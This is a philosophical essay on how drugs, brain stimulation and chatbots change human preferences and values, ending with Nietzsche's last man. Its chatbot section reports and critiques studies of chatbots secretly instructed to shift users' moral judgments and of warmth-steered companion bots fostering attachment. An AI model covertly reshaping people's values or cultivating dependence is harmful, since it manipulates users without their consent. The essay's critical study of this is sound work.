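# Value drift and the moral significance of changing human preferences with technology

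## What it means for values to change

People's wants and values change over their lives, and technology is one of the causes. Suspected technological influences include psychiatric drugs, brain electrodes, television, social media and chatbots, and genetic selection may one day join them. Decision theorists ask how a person can choose rationally when the choice will alter what she wants. Moral philosophers ask whether a desire produced by a pill or a skilled persuader belongs to the person who has it, whether satisfying it benefits her, and whether other people have to respect it. Writers on the long-term future consider whole societies, whose values might drift in a direction nobody would have chosen or become fixed before anyone has noticed the mistakes in them.

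### Preferences and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another, which Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff call a subjective comparative evaluation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A person can have a preference that never shows in what they do. For example, someone with a raffle ticket may prefer winning the bicycle to winning the food hamper, though she will never get to choose between them.

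Many preferences serve other preferences. A shopper prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities, and if she stops believing this, she may well choose a different toothpaste. A basic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Her preference for one brand of mustard over another is basic if she just likes the taste.

People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she did not want it has a second-order preference that conflicts with her craving.

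Not every basic preference is a value. A value is a lasting basic preference that the person also regards as right or worthwhile to have. The gap between liking and valuing is a theme that van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, take from the American pragmatist John Dewey, who wrote that "the fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability". Their example is a hungry woman, Jane, who sits down to lunch with her brother and four slices of bread. Her immediate wish is to eat all four. But she also values sharing, so she stops to ask what she ought to do, and decides that she may take three, since she is hungrier than he is. (Her brother might have liked a say in this, as van de Poel and Kudina point out.)

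Dewey allowed that means and ends can be separated in analysis, but he held that every end is provisional and a means to some further end. This view leaves little room for permanently basic preferences, which affects how we describe what has changed when a person changes her mind.

### New information or new preferences?

Nora Ammann's essay *1. Premise one* (2023), which comes out of research on how to make AI systems act on human values, gives an example of a change that is not really a change of values. Someone wants to keep a yellow box nearby because she likes chocolates and believes there are some inside. When she finds out that the box is empty, she loses interest in it, but she likes chocolate as much as before.

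Decision theory can state the difference precisely. In a model that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977, the utility of an option X is an average over all the ways the world might be if X is true, with more weight on the more probable ones:

U(X) = Σ u(w) × P(w | X)

Here w is one complete way the world might be, u(w) is how good the person finds it, and P(w | X) is how probable she thinks w is, given X. New information changes P but not u, while a change in basic preferences changes u.

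A change in belief and a change in values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman rates a chocolate at 10 and an empty box at 0, and is 90 per cent sure that a box on the shelf holds a chocolate. Fetching the box is then worth 9 to her. If she learns that it is empty, the probability falls to zero and fetching it is worth nothing. The same is true if she still believes the chocolate is there but stops liking chocolate overnight, because her rating falls from 10 to zero. She leaves the box on the shelf in either case, so an onlooker who sees only that cannot tell whether her beliefs or her values changed.

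In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and incomes, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. Ammann objects that this kind of explanation is too easy, because one can always posit a deeper, fixed desire behind a change. If a man comes to love poetry, one can say that he wanted pleasure all along and has found a new source of it. But that account doesn't help predict whether he will take to jazz next, and a theory that fits every possible outcome doesn't explain the one that occurred. She seems right, though her objection shows only that the fixed-preference account is empty in such cases, not that it is false.

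Even the person herself may be unable to tell whether a preference is basic or rests on her beliefs. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a rich man who grew up poor and still has an aversion to luxury goods. Brandt thought the man could get over it by firmly and repeatedly telling himself that his situation had changed. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, who discuss the case in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, reply that this depends on what the aversion rests on. If he fears that spending will ruin him, knowing his bank balance should cure him, and the aversion was never basic. But if the fear has hardened into a trait, he can agree that he could afford any luxury and still dislike them all without being mistaken. Information can also change a basic preference without being a reason for the change. A sociable person who learns of a death may permanently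 lose her taste for company, though nothing in the news made company less worth having.

Ammann also argues that basic change does occur. Because human minds are limited, people run into situations they had never conceived of and so could not already have held a view on. When they form one, something new enters their values. An opponent could say that the value was dormant from the start. Ammann replies that dormant values would have to unfold in only one way, whereas people's values can develop in several. A child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or an adult who wants a strong state with a monopoly on force because that also limits violence.

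### Kinds of value change

Value change is any change in the values of a person or a society, good or bad, whatever caused it. Ammann sorts it into three kinds. In value replacement, a new value replaces an old one on the same matter. For example, Anna used to eat meat, but she changes her view of the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In value development, someone gains a new value without losing an old one, as when Bob, who has long prized courage, comes to prize compassion as well. In value refinement, an existing value becomes more detailed. Clara once thought that honesty meant not saying things she knew to be false, and now she thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann does not insist that the three kinds cover every case or never overlap.

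She sets two conditions for a genuine change in values. The change must make a real difference to how the person reasons and acts, and it must have been possible for the change to go another way. Clara, for example, could have refined her idea of honesty to allow white lies instead. Obedience at gunpoint is not a genuine change, because the victim acts against values she still has.

Something like refinement also happens to whole societies. When Google released Glass in 2013, a pair of spectacles with a camera and an internet connection, it promised wearers control over their own data, which was how people had come to understand privacy. In van de Poel and Kudina's account, that control did not help other people in a changing room, who could not see whether the wearer was filming. People still valued privacy, but they began to work out what it required between strangers in a public place,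 a question the older idea had not covered.

A change in values can be welcome or unwelcome. Moral progress is value change for the better, in which people adopt sounder values because they grasp reasons they had missed. The turn against slavery is the usual example. Value drift is value change that is not a response to good reasons and that nobody chose as a whole, so it leads to good values only by luck. For example, a junior lawyer takes a job to pay for her painting. Every year she has some excuse for staying late at work, and after twenty years painting bores her and she cares about little except the firm. She was never persuaded by an argument against painting, and she never decided to become this person.

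The term can also be defined much more broadly. Ammann notes in a footnote that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, treats any change of values as undesirable or irrational. An agent who judges the future by her present values must expect a later self with different values to make worse choices. By that standard, Clara's better understanding of honesty is a loss, which is a good reason to keep the narrower definition.

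Lock-in is the opposite danger, in which one generation or group fixes its values so firmly that later people cannot revise them. A society could prevent all drift this way, but it would also preserve its errors. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, raises similar worries that AI systems might change people's values by unacceptable means or block changes that people would have been right to make.

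### Three routes from technology to values

Technology can change values by changing people's options and the consequences of choosing them. Ammann gives the example of contraception, where more reliable methods reduced the risk of pregnancy from sex. Attitudes to marriage and to the social role and rights of women changed with it, and this change could begin without anyone being argued out of their earlier views.

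Technology can also change values by altering what people see and hear. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has argued that obstetric ultrasound does this. The scan shows the foetus on a screen as separate from its mother, which makes it easier to think of the foetus as an individual with claims of its own. Persuasive media and conversational machines work the same way, except that somebody may have designed them to bring about a particular change.

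Finally, technology can act on the brain or the genome. In *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) describe a patient, Mr. B., whose doctors treated his obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that processes reward. About half a year after the operation, he developed a passion for Johnny Cash. This is a single case, and the psychiatrists acknowledge that his new self-confidence may have shaped his taste. Genetic selection could affect the dispositions future people are born with, without changing the mind of anyone already alive.

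### Welfare and the three questions

Whether a change in values is good for the people who undergo it depends on what welfare is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers have three main theories. Hedonists identify welfare with pleasure or a similar state of mind. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, is that this view is too lenient toward arrangements that keep oppressed people happy. Preference theorists hold that a person does well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Since people want things out of ignorance and want things that defeat their own purposes, many of these theorists count only the preferences she would have after calm, clear and fully informed thought, which are hard to identify. Objective list theorists name goods, such as knowledge, friendship and health, that benefit a person whether or not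 she wants them. They must then defend the list against people who want something else. These theories have different implications when preferences change. If only pleasure counts, a device that makes people easy to please makes them better off. A preference theorist must first say whether the old preferences or the new ones count. On a list theory, something does not become good for a person merely because she has started to want it.

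A changed preference raises three questions. Is it authentic, meaning the person's own? Does satisfying it benefit her? Was the change legitimate, meaning it came about in an acceptable way, regardless of which preference resulted?

The answers need not agree, as the case of Mr. B. illustrates, although what changed in him was a taste and hardly a value. He had suffered from his disorder for 46 years. He gave written consent to treatment, and within six months his score on the standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). Music had never mattered much to him, though he liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. After hearing "Ring of Fire" on the radio, he listened to almost nothing but Johnny Cash for years, and Mantione and colleagues report that he never tired of it. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back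 to his old favourites.

His new taste for Johnny Cash clearly gave him pleasure. The way he acquired it also seems acceptable, since he had agreed to the treatment and his doctors were trying to relieve his compulsions, not change his taste in music. It is much harder to say whether the taste was his own. It came and went with the stimulator's battery, yet he welcomed the man he had become and called himself "Mr. B. II". If the doctors had secretly adjusted the current just to make him like Johnny Cash, he would have enjoyed the songs just as much, but he would have had every right to be furious.

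## Evidence that drugs, brain stimulation and chatbots change what people want

Mr. B. is only one patient, but his taste for Johnny Cash came and went with his stimulator's battery, so researchers could compare his preferences with and without stimulation. Researchers who study drugs and chatbots have followed hundreds or thousands of people, but they can rarely switch the cause off and on again. They also have to work out whether a preference, a passing urge or a belief changed, or only the number someone happened to choose on a rating scale that day.

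### New compulsions in Parkinson's patients

Parkinson's disease gradually reduces the brain's supply of dopamine, a chemical that regulates movement. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who take agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Neurologists call these problems impulse control disorders.

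The early evidence came mostly from case reports and small samples. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) examined 3,090 patients and found the disorders to be more common among those taking dopamine agonists. The people rating the patients did not know who was taking which drug, so they were less likely to find a gambling problem just because they expected one. A manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, but a study in Luxembourg found a similar pattern. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reported signs of a disorder in 15.4 per cent of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of 217 who did not take them.

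A snapshot like this cannot show whether the drug or the compulsion came first, so *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 recently diagnosed patients for about three years on average. Of the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, 94 developed one. The five-year incidence was 52 per cent among people who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12 per cent among people who never had, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). Risk was higher with higher doses and longer use. Of 30 patients with a disorder who stopped taking the drug, half no longer had it after a year.

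The dose effect and the recoveries make it likely that the drugs cause the compulsions. But nobody assigned the drugs at random, and doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway. Thirty patients is also a small number, and some of them might have recovered without stopping the drug. Patients also differ in vulnerability. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* describes a Spanish cohort in which the risk again rose with the dose, but the patients with a disorder were also more likely to have had one before. For some of them, the drug may have strengthened an old inclination rather than created a new one.

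### Wanting without liking

A dopamine agonist might make gambling more enjoyable, or it might make people want to gamble more without enjoying it more. The psychologists Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that dopamine drives wanting rather than liking. In the 1980s most researchers, at first including Robinson and Berridge, thought dopamine produced pleasure.

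Experiments on rats changed researchers' minds about whether dopamine produces pleasure. A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does, so an experimenter can tell whether it likes a taste without waiting to see if it seeks more. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank of their own accord, but they reacted normally when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. If dopamine produced pleasure, they should have stopped licking their lips. When the experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no sign of liking it more. In later studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward, but not how much they said they liked it.

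Robinson and Berridge use this to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug, and this can last for months or years. The person then wants the drug more and more, even if she likes it no more than before, or likes it less. This would explain why people relapse long after the distress of withdrawal has passed, which is hard to explain on the rival theory that addicts take drugs mainly to escape that distress. Most people who try an addictive drug do not become addicted. Even with heroin, only 25 to 40 per cent do.

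*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review, however, treats cases where wanting and liking diverge as exceptions, which mostly arise when something artificially interferes with the dopamine system. On this view, people ordinarily want things because they find them rewarding. Mr. B.'s electrodes were in one of the main targets of the dopamine system, and he evidently both liked Johnny Cash and wanted to hear him.

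Robinson and Berridge use "wanting" to mean an urge that a cue sets off and that the person may not know she has. They put the word in quotation marks to distinguish this urge from everyday desire, which has a goal that the person could state, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains. In one experiment, cocaine users could press a button for a very low dose of cocaine or a button for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

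It is doubtful that these users preferred the cocaine, since as far as they could tell they ranked the two buttons the same. A Parkinson's patient who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it is like the smoker who wishes she did not want a cigarette, because his new urge conflicts with preferences he still has. But the neurologist Laura Boylan, quoted by the American Academy of Neurology, points out that some patients may not consider the disorder a problem at all. In their case it is more plausible that the drug has changed a preference, perhaps even a value. The prevalence figures count both kinds of patient together.

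### How much answers change by themselves

Studies of chatbots mostly ask people to rate or choose something and then ask again later. But people change their answers even when nobody has tried to influence them.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how long they had been waiting, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices, including the same six pairs shown twice each, in a shuffled layout so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

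On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. So if 15 per cent of participants in another study gave a different answer after talking to a chatbot, that alone would not show that the chatbot had any effect.

Some of the changes looked random, perhaps because of tiredness or wandering attention. But other participants seemed to simplify, relying on fewer of the eight facts as the sessions went on. They may have decided on reflection that a patient's drinking should not count against him, or they may have been bored and wanted to finish. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone are a poor guide to why people change their minds.

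Experimenters can account for random changes by adding a comparison group that answers the same questions as often. If they assign people to the groups at random, chance and boredom should affect both groups about equally, and any remaining difference between the averages comes from the treatment.

Another, subtler problem is regression to the mean. Suppose a man thinks an act deserves 7 out of 9 for immorality but gives it a 9 because he is in a bad mood. The next week, he will probably rate it closer to 7. If an experimenter selects people who gave high ratings and argues for leniency, their average rating will fall even if the argument persuades no one.

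### Chatbots that argue about morality

The work of Keswani and colleagues and the four chatbot studies below are all preprints, papers that researchers post without waiting for peer review.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong, most of them young, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral they found the acts in various scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. The participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided discussing morality. They rated the scenarios again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated them again about two weeks later.

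Where the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 at the follow-up. Only 26 people contributed to this result, since the others had not given any low ratings beforehand. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 at the follow-up. The ratings of the comparison scenarios barely changed.

The design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. The chatbot argued for leniency whenever someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness whenever it was below 5, so it pushed these ratings in the direction they would have drifted anyway. The comparison scenarios do little to address this, because their average rating was already near the middle of the scale, where rises and falls would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses in their supplement rule out this explanation. Choosing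 the direction of persuasion at random would have been more convincing, but they did that only for ratings of exactly 5.

Some of their other claims are stronger than the data support. They say that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant. They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is trying to influence them and still like that person.

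Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits (deontology), and the other from what would produce the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). They randomly assigned 124 people to one of the two chatbots. Everyone first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with their chatbot and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more alone.

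A person's answer to one dilemma is weak evidence of the principles behind it. Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five might care a great deal about the rule against killing, or might not care enough about the five. The researchers therefore used a statistical method to combine the answers to all 20 dilemmas into two scores, one for each kind of moral thinking.

After the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than those who had talked to the utilitarian one. On utilitarian thinking, the utilitarian chatbot's group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher. Two weeks later, these gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay", but this understates the decline in the rule-based gap, which had shrunk by about two fifths. The remaining differences were still substantial.

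The experiment had no control group that answered the dilemmas without talking to a chatbot. This makes it harder to say how far each chatbot moved people, but chance would not explain why two randomly formed groups moved in opposite directions, each towards its own chatbot's principles. A more serious limitation is that people discussed the same 20 dilemmas they were later tested on, so some may have remembered their verdicts without adopting any general principle. The researchers report that in a second experiment the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies, which memory of the dilemmas would not easily explain.

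A new rating of a single case is weak evidence that these people's values changed. If a chatbot gets someone to imagine that the manager's relative has a sick child to support, he may judge the promotion less harshly because he pictures a different situation, even though his values are the same. A shift across 20 dilemmas is more like a change in values. Each chatbot also raised the score for its own kind of thinking without changing the other score, which resembles what Ammann calls value development. But two weeks is a short time for a value to last, and an answer to a dilemma does not show whether the person stands by the way of thinking that produced it.

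### Chatbots as company

A chatbot can also change what people want by being pleasant company, without arguing for anything. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, two randomised trials with 3,534 people in total. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

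The researchers controlled how friendly the chatbot was in the way a pharmacologist controls a dose. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers, v, that goes with seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing an interest in the user. They then replaced the model's internal state h with

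h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot was very warm, at λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Chance decided which of five doses each participant got, and whether they talked about personal matters or politics.

At first, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging, and the rest came from people finding the warm ones less engaging.

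By contrast, attachment increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and those with warm chatbots were 6 points sadder on average. This sadness increased over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm chatbot also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect on this intention a month later. People felt less and less understood by their chatbots, and a month with a warm chatbot made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

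The effects were largest at a moderate dose of about λ = 0.5, and very warm chatbots put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28 without any steering.

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results in terms of wanting and liking, but sadness at the end of a conversation is a conscious feeling, not what Robinson and Berridge mean by "wanting". The sadness may also be ordinary. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad to leave a job they were getting tired of without being addicted to it.

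There is also a problem with how the researchers sort individuals. They report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. But wanting and liking can each rise or fall, which gives four combinations, and about a quarter of the participants would have landed in each if everyone's answers had drifted at random. The comparison between the groups is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

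In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues asked more directly whether people come to prefer an AI as a confidant. In their month-long trial, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and they could say yes to both.

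| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The people who stuck to impersonal topics used ChatGPT just as long and answered the same questions, but their preferences hardly changed. This is evidence against random drift and against the idea that any regular use of a chatbot makes people want to confide in it.

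The main weakness is that the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Before the first conversation, 31.6 per cent of the personal group were open to confiding in an AI, compared with 20.2 per cent of the impersonal group. Random assignment should have made these figures roughly equal, so dropouts and exclusions may have skewed the result. The researchers adjusted for people's starting preferences, but this cannot fully make up for losing more than half the sample. They also relied on what people said they would do, and did not check whom they turned to when something went wrong.

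Even if the shift is real, it need not be a change in basic preferences. Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, which randomly assigned people to talk to either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. People who had asked for a human but got the AI came away with a much higher opinion of the emotional support an AI can give. They may always have wanted someone to listen without judging them, and learned that an AI could do this.

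This explanation fits less well with what Kirk and colleagues found. Their participants felt less understood as the month went on, so they were hardly discovering how well the chatbot understood them. Perhaps most tellingly, people with warm chatbots rated them 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from "tool" to "friend", although their average rating was still nearer to "tool". The difference was present after a week and did not fade. People want a tool for what it does, but they usually want a friend's company at least partly for its own sake. If these participants had begun to want the chatbot's company for its own sake, they had acquired a new basic preference. But they were rating the chatbot, not their own desires, and someone can call a chatbot a friend while mainly wanting its help with emails.

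## Nietzsche's last man

Experiments can show that people's wants have changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. Suppose a whole society gradually came to want little except comfort, without being tricked or forced, and was pleased when it got it. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche called such people the last men in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, a philosophical novel whose first part came out in 1883. The novel's hero thinks them the most contemptible of all.

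### The speech in the market place

After ten years alone in the mountains, Zarathustra comes down to share his wisdom. In the nearest town he finds a crowd waiting for a tightrope walker. He tells them that human beings must overcome themselves and make way for something higher, the Übermensch, or "overman" in Adrian Del Caro's translation. Someone shouts that they have heard enough about the tightrope walker and would now like to see him, and everybody laughs.

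In section 5 of the Prologue, Zarathustra therefore appeals instead to the townspeople's pride in their education, which distinguishes them from goatherds. He shows them a figure they might become. Del Caro translates the figure's name as "last human being" because the German word Mensch covers both sexes, but many English writers still say "last man".

The last men have much of what people ordinarily hope for. They live longer than anyone before them. They have left the regions where life was hard for warmer ones. They look after their health. They work because it entertains them, but never so hard that it becomes a strain. Nobody gets rich or poor, and nobody wants to rule. They still quarrel but soon make up, since quarrelling upsets the stomach. They take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams, and a lot at the end for a pleasant death.

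The last man does not know what he lacks. He asks, "What is love? What is creation? What is longing? What is a star?" and blinks. He is clever and knows all about the past, which he finds ridiculous because he thinks the whole world used to be mad. Everyone wants the same things, and anyone who feels differently voluntarily enters an asylum. For Zarathustra, the worst thing about the last man is that he can no longer despise himself.

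Zarathustra expects his description of the last man to appall the crowd, but they interrupt him with cheers, beg him to turn them into last men, and tell him he can keep the overman. The description plainly failed to disgust them. Their answer is not a considered choice between two ways of life, though, because they had hardly listened to his earlier speeches and may be making fun of him.

Soon afterwards the tightrope walker falls and lands beside Zarathustra. The dying man says he is not much more than an animal taught to dance with blows and small treats. Zarathustra replies that the man made danger his vocation and that there is nothing contemptible about that. A last man would never have climbed onto the rope and would have lived much longer.

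### Contentment and endorsement

The scene suggests an argument, though Nietzsche does not present it as one. The last men are content and would endorse their condition if they thought about it, yet their lives lack something of great worth. So contentment and endorsement do not settle whether a life, or a culture, is good.

A hedonist has to say that the last men do well, because they feel fine. A preference theorist seems committed to the same conclusion, because the last men get what they want. Only an objective list theorist can easily explain what is wrong with their lives.

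The last men may not be content, since they take poison to get pleasant dreams. The philosopher Eugen Fink, quoted in *¿Quién es el último hombre de Nietzsche?* (Oyarzún-Montes, 2025), thought that they busied themselves with small tasks to escape a horrible boredom. *Nietzsche's New Happiness* (Reginster, 2007) gives a reason to expect boredom in people who live like this. Reginster starts from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's view that a bored person has every particular thing he wants but still wants something to want. Reginster points out that this cannot be quite right, because a prisoner who badly wants to get out is still bored when he can do nothing about it. People also get bored when they have plenty to do but all of it is easy. Reginster concludes that boredom is the frustration of a desire for challenging activity. If the last men still have this desire, their undemanding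 work should bore them.

If the last men still had some desire for challenge, even a hedonist could object to their way of life. They are a problem for hedonism only if they have lost that desire altogether, which is at least conceivable. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that, after losing their dopamine, still enjoyed sugar but never went looking for it. This suggests that a brain can still feel pleasure after losing much of its drive.

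Whether the last men would endorse their condition is also debatable. They like it and seem proud of it, since they claim to have invented happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Ethics* describes them as committed to ease and comfort no matter what they must give up, so they value comfort and don't just enjoy it. But to endorse a way of life is to approve of it on reflection, which is hard to do without understanding the alternatives. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a fool who prefers his own condition to that of Socrates does so because he knows only his own side of the question. The last men have to ask what longing is, so they are in no position to decide that they are better off without it. A preference theorist who counts only well-informed preferences can therefore dismiss their approval without giving up her theory.

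A better-informed last man poses a problem for this reply. Suppose he has read the poems and the biographies, understands what Goethe got out of decades of effort, and still prefers his garden and an early night. Most people know somebody like this, and it is much less obvious that he is missing anything he ought to have. The reply is convincing against endorsement that rests on ignorance, but it weakens the more the last man knows.

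Nietzsche's complaint may be about the last men's individual lives or about their culture. Zarathustra begins his speech by saying that it is time for humanity to set itself a goal. Someone could agree that a world of last men would be a sad end to human history and still think that each of them has a good life.

### What the last men are missing

On one reading, the last man lacks excellence. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, an essay first published in English in 2007, interprets Nietzsche as a perfectionist, someone who thinks that human excellences, such as knowledge or the achievement of difficult goals, are good whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. Many perfectionists have added that the most excellent life is also the most pleasant, or the one that people want most deep down. Hurka credits Nietzsche with rejecting this comforting claim. Nietzsche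 thought that great achievements require great suffering and that people often prefer what is bad for them, so a contented society has no particular reason to think it is doing well. Hurka also thinks that Nietzsche judges goals partly by how far they extend, especially in time, and how well they fit together. The last man's goals extend very little, since he seeks only one little pleasure for the day and another for the night.

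Reginster's work suggests another account of happiness, as the overcoming of resistance. Reginster argues that Nietzsche's "will to power" is a desire for the activity of overcoming obstacles, though the phrase sounds like a wish to dominate people. A person can satisfy this desire only by pursuing something else she wants. A chess player has to want to win, or she is not really playing, but she also wants an opponent good enough to beat her. When she wins, the game is over and she needs a new one. If happiness consists in this activity, it can never be a state in which there is nothing left to want, which is the happiness the last men think they have invented.

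In *The Fanatic and the Last Man*, Katsafanas applies the same idea to the last man, though he notes that Reginster has since changed his view of the will to power. Katsafanas adds that the will to power involves growth as well as struggle. People grow by sticking with something for a long time, and the last man is not devoted to anything. He has plenty of everyday values, such as warmth and good digestion, but no highest values. A highest value overrides other values, gives life a point, arouses feelings such as reverence and dread, and usually requires great sacrifice.

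Katsafanas also has an explanation of how people lose their highest values. Someone who gives up comfort for God will want to know that God exists, and if she comes to doubt it, the sacrifice starts to look pointless. Ordinary pleasures such as naps don't need a philosophical justification for people to keep pursuing them. So a culture where people demand a justification for everything will tend to lose its highest values and keep the rest. An individual last man can pick up this attitude without thinking it through, much as a medieval Christian could pick up Christianity without doing any theology.

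If the old highest values really had no justification, people who gave them up were responding to a good reason, and the last man is not a product of value drift. Katsafanas thinks we can avoid this conclusion, because a person can be devoted to something without believing that everyone ought to value it. Nietzsche kept writing through headaches and nausea when almost nobody read him. On this view, it was enough that he would have chosen the same work again, knowing the hardship it involved. But a last man might say the same about his comfortable life. Katsafanas accepts that last men may affirm their everyday lives, so he also judges them by their will to power.

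Zarathustra himself emphasizes the ability to despise oneself. He means the ability to look at what one wants and find it unworthy, not low self-esteem. In an earlier speech he praises the hour in which a person's happiness, reason and virtue all come to seem poor to her. The last men have lost this ability. As Oyarzún-Montes explains, they consider themselves the summit of history, so they see no need to want anything different. They have also stopped creating new values, and they could hardly start again without first becoming dissatisfied with the old ones.

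These answers can lead to different judgments about the same person. Suppose a last man takes up chess and becomes very good after ten years of work. He now overcomes resistance, is devoted to something, and has achieved modest excellence. But if it never occurs to him to ask whether chess deserves ten years of his life, he is still unable to despise himself. The reverse is also possible, since an idle, bitter man may despise himself every day and achieve nothing.

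The ability to despise oneself seems the most important of these for judging changes in values. People need it to notice that their values have gone wrong, and without it they are stuck with whatever values they happen to have. The last men's society is close to lock-in, even though nobody set out to make its values permanent or has to defend them by force. One can also care about this ability without sharing Nietzsche's admiration for Napoleon.

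### Objections

Nietzsche was sceptical about objective value. "The deeper one looks, the more our valuations disappear," he wrote in a notebook that Katsafanas quotes. This makes it unclear by what standard the last men are missing anything. Nietzsche's later answer was that life itself is will to power, so whatever increases power is good. But even if every living thing seeks power, it does not follow that power is good. Hurka thinks that such attempts to derive values from facts about human nature fail, and that a perfectionist does better to treat "it is good to develop what is essential to us" as a moral principle in its own right, which people can reject if they find it unappealing.

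*Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) rejects Hurka's interpretation and argues that Nietzsche's perfectionism expresses the outlook of a "noble type" of person. This reading fits better with Nietzsche's scepticism, but it gives the last men no reason to care what he thinks of them. The remaining argument is addressed to the reader. Anyone who would refuse to become a last man, even with a guarantee of contentment, already believes that contentment is not enough. The argument gives people who would accept, like the crowd in the market place, no reason to change their minds.

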